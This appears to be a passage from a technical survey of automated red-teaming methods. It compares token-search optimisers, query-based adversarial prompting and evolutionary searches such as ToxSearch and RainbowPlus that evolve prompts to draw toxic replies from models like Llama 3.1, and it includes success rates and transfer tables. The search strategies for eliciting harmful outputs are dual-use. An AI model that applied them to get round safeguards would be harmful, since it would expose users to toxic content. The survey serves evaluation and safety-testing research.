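None of these three experiments looked for failures. The two on language models tuned prompts for accuracy, and the one on SDXL Turbo tuned them for image quality and fit.

### Searching over tokens

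*Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* searches for unwanted behaviour through a text interface. It searches over embeddings and converts each candidate to the nearest tokens before running the model. It uses two optimisers, neither of which is CMA-ES.

The first is a loose adaptation of the Square Attack. It adds isotropic Gaussian noise to a random tenth of the numbers, tries several versions and keeps the best. The second, TuRBO, fits a statistical model to the results so far to predict which untested points are promising. It searches only inside a box around the best point. It doubles the sides of the box after a series of successes and halves them after a series of failures, much as an evolution strategy adapts its step size.

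The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. The search had to find four tokens, represented by 3,072 numbers in total, that made the generator draw a chosen kind of object. A search succeeded if an image classifier recognised that object in at least three of five images.

| Task | TuRBO | Square Attack adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Any tokens, 400 specific classes | 18.5% | 1.5% |
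| Any tokens, 150 broader classes | 42.0% | 12.7% |
| Tokens placed before a fixed description, specific classes | 25.0% | 0% |
| Tokens placed before a fixed description, broader classes | 37.3% | 0% |

The budget was 5,000 prompts for the first two tasks and 10,000 for the others. TuRBO's lead suggests that learning from earlier results can help even when the search has to map its candidates to the nearest tokens. But TuRBO learns a model of the loss rather than a covariance for its samples, and the two methods differ in many other ways.

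On the first task, the names of all 400 classes were single tokens that the search could use. Typing the name would presumably have worked for many classes, yet even TuRBO usually failed.

In a test that banned tokens closely related to the target, TuRBO found four tokens that together produced pictures of lizards. None of the four did so alone, so a search that evaluates each token separately could miss the combination.

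The same methods also searched for six tokens that would make Vicuna 13B, a chatbot from 2023, give strange replies. They scored each reply by its perplexity, which is higher when another model, GPT-2, assigns the text a lower probability. The searches often raised perplexity about tenfold, and the replies included nonsense and text in German or Chinese. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English, so even a sensible German reply can have high perplexity.

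Embeddings can also be used only to find similar words. The genetic algorithm of Singh and colleagues proposes replacements this way, so it never has to convert an arbitrary vector to a token.

### One position at a time

A coordinate-wise search over tokens starts with a complete sequence, tries replacements at one position, keeps the best and moves to another. It needs neither embeddings nor a step size. It tests each new token with the earlier changes in place, but it can miss pairs such as "not bad", which help only if both words are changed at once.

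The number of queries depends mostly on how many token replacements the search considers. With 20 positions and 50,000 tokens, one full pass takes a million queries. A shortlist of 50 tokens per position reduces this to 1,000, but the search then misses any failure that requires a token outside the shortlist.

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) found that searching for adversarial inputs by querying a remote language model produced chosen harmful outputs more reliably than reusing inputs found on another model.

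Nobody appears to have compared such a search with CMA-ES on the same language model and with the same budget, so it is unknown which succeeds more often. Greedy search did very well against film-review classifiers, but a chatbot is probably a harder target because the search has to change a whole reply rather than a single label.

### Rewriting whole prompts

In *ToxSearch*, Shelar and Desell (2025) looked for questions that lead a language model to give toxic replies. They started with 100 questions from public test collections. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) edited the questions, and another answered them. Google's Perspective service scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how likely a reader would be to find it toxic.

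The program classes a question as elite if it scores at least 70% of the best score so far, and removes questions that score 3% or less of the best. It usually edits one elite and one non-elite question per generation. If the best score stops rising, it also edits a second non-elite to explore more widely. If the average score falls, the extra question is an elite instead.

Ten of the 12 kinds of edit change a single question, for example by swapping a word, adding a negation, paraphrasing, or translating it into Hindi and back. The other two combine a pair of questions. An edited question may differ in meaning from the original, so the search is for any question that causes a toxic reply rather than for a slight change to a harmless one.

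All 12 kinds of edit lowered the toxicity score on average, and only 2% to 8% of attempts produced a new elite. The search still made progress because selection kept the rare improvements.

Shelar and Desell report that small word swaps were the most productive edits per attempt. Paraphrases and changes of style more often failed because the editing model refused or didn't follow its instructions. This ranking is tentative because, after correction for multiple comparisons, the rate of new elites differed clearly in only one of 66 pairs of edit types.

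One edit prompts the editing model to write a new question, given the ten highest-scoring ones. It produced elites most often, in 8.3% of attempts, even though 44% of its attempts were invalid. Shelar and Desell recommend using it sparingly, partly because its average drop in toxicity was the largest, at 0.18. That comparison may make this edit look worse than it is, because they measured its drop from the best of the ten examples, but measured the drop for edits of a single question from that question.

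### Transfer to other models

Shelar and Desell then gave 437 elite questions to six other models. The table shows the average toxicity of the replies and the share that were refusals or otherwise invalid.

| Model | Released | Mean toxicity | Invalid replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, used in the search | 2024 | 0.342 | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2024 | 0.240 | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 0.208 | 0.5% |
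| Llama 3.2 1B | 2024 | 0.193 | 25.6% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 2024 | 0.189 | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 0.189 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2024 | 0.158 | 43.9% |

(The paper prints "1B" beside both Llama 3.2 averages, but its discussion identifies the 3B model as the one with the lowest.)

The paper's conclusion describes transfer as strongest within the Llama family, which contradicts these figures. Of the six models, Qwen and Mistral had the highest averages, and Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest. Refusals may explain much of that low average. If refusals scored close to zero, the 3B model's other replies averaged about 0.28, higher than Qwen's average.

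The drop from 0.342 probably also overstates how much the questions depend on the original model. The search scored each question on one random reply and kept those with high scores, so some questions were kept by chance. The average score of the kept questions would probably fall in a second test on Llama 3.1 itself. Shelar and Desell do not report such a test, which would show how much of the drop comes from changing models.

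All seven models are at least two years old and have at most about nine billion parameters. *REPRO* (2026) tests evolutionary search on a wider range of models and reports a 100% success rate on three standard test sets across 36 models from 11 families.

### Separate species

A search that always keeps the highest scores can end up with many versions of one question. To prevent this, *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) divides the questions into species that evolve side by side. The distance between two questions depends 70% on their meaning, as measured by embeddings, and 30% on the toxicity profile of the replies. A new question joins the nearest species if it is within 0.25 of that species' best member. Otherwise it goes into a reserve, where it may later start a new species.

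Under that limit, two questions whose replies have the same profile can share a species even if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is as low as 0.29. A species may therefore cover a whole topic, not just different wordings of one question.

In five runs per method on Llama 3.1 8B, the highest toxicity was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without. The median of the top ten scores was 0.66 with species and 0.45 without. One sentence in the paper gives a maximum toxicity of 1.0, which conflicts with its other figures.

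A larger comparison on the same model did not confirm this advantage. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compared the methods at 1,000 evaluations with seven runs each. The median peak was slightly lower with species than without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The version with species also had lower best scores over the course of the run. This comparison is fairer than the earlier one, which fixed the number of generations and so may have given the methods different numbers of evaluations. Seven runs are still too few to rule out a moderate difference in the peak.

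The larger comparison also included RainbowPlus (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025), which stores prompts in a grid like that of MAP-Elites but lets each cell hold several prompts. *RainbowPlus* reports a success rate of 95.6% on Ministral-8B, a model from 2024, compared with 54.4% for an earlier grid-based method.

RainbowPlus found toxic prompts with a wider spread of meanings, while the search with species found more separate clusters. A tester who wants broad coverage may therefore prefer RainbowPlus, and one who wants several examples of each problem may prefer the search with species. Prompts with similar meanings can still produce harmless replies, so a cluster of failing prompts is not necessarily a failure region.

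### Selection without a covariance

Like CMA-ES, these whole-prompt searches use selection, but they have no mean or covariance matrix and don't learn which changes work well together. If a prompt containing both a negation and a word swap succeeds, the search keeps that prompt but does not become more likely to combine those edits in other prompts.

Selection in ToxSearch can depend on the scores themselves as well as their ranking. Suppose the best question scores 0.5 and another scores 0.4. The second is an elite because it reaches 80% of the best score. If the tester squares all the scores, they become 0.25 and 0.16. The second question then reaches only 64% and is no longer an elite, although the order has not changed. CMA-ES would treat both sets of scores alike because it uses only their ranking.

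The editing model has already learned from its training text which words fit together, so it can change several words at once and still produce a sensible question. A covariance would otherwise have to learn some of these correlations. Tiling similarly supplies correlations for images. In both cases, the correlations come from general knowledge about the inputs rather than from the failures of the model being tested.

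Learning a covariance from the failures would be difficult with so few evaluations. The search measures the distance between questions using embeddings of 384 numbers. Even if a program could turn every point in the embedding space into a sensible question, 1,000 evaluations at CMA-ES's default rates would replace only about 0.3% of the covariance matrix. Each evaluation took about 46 seconds in the sequential runs with species, so 10,000 evaluations would take more than five days. Using four parallel workers made the search about three times as fast without clearly changing the peak toxicity it found.

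Learning how often to use each of the 12 edits would be more realistic, and Shelar and Desell suggest this for future work. It resembles a coordinate-wise search that learns which coordinates to try most often. The program could also learn which pairs of edits work well together, since there are only 66 pairs. Comparing these two versions would show whether learned correlations help find failing prompts, without requiring the search to move through embedding space.
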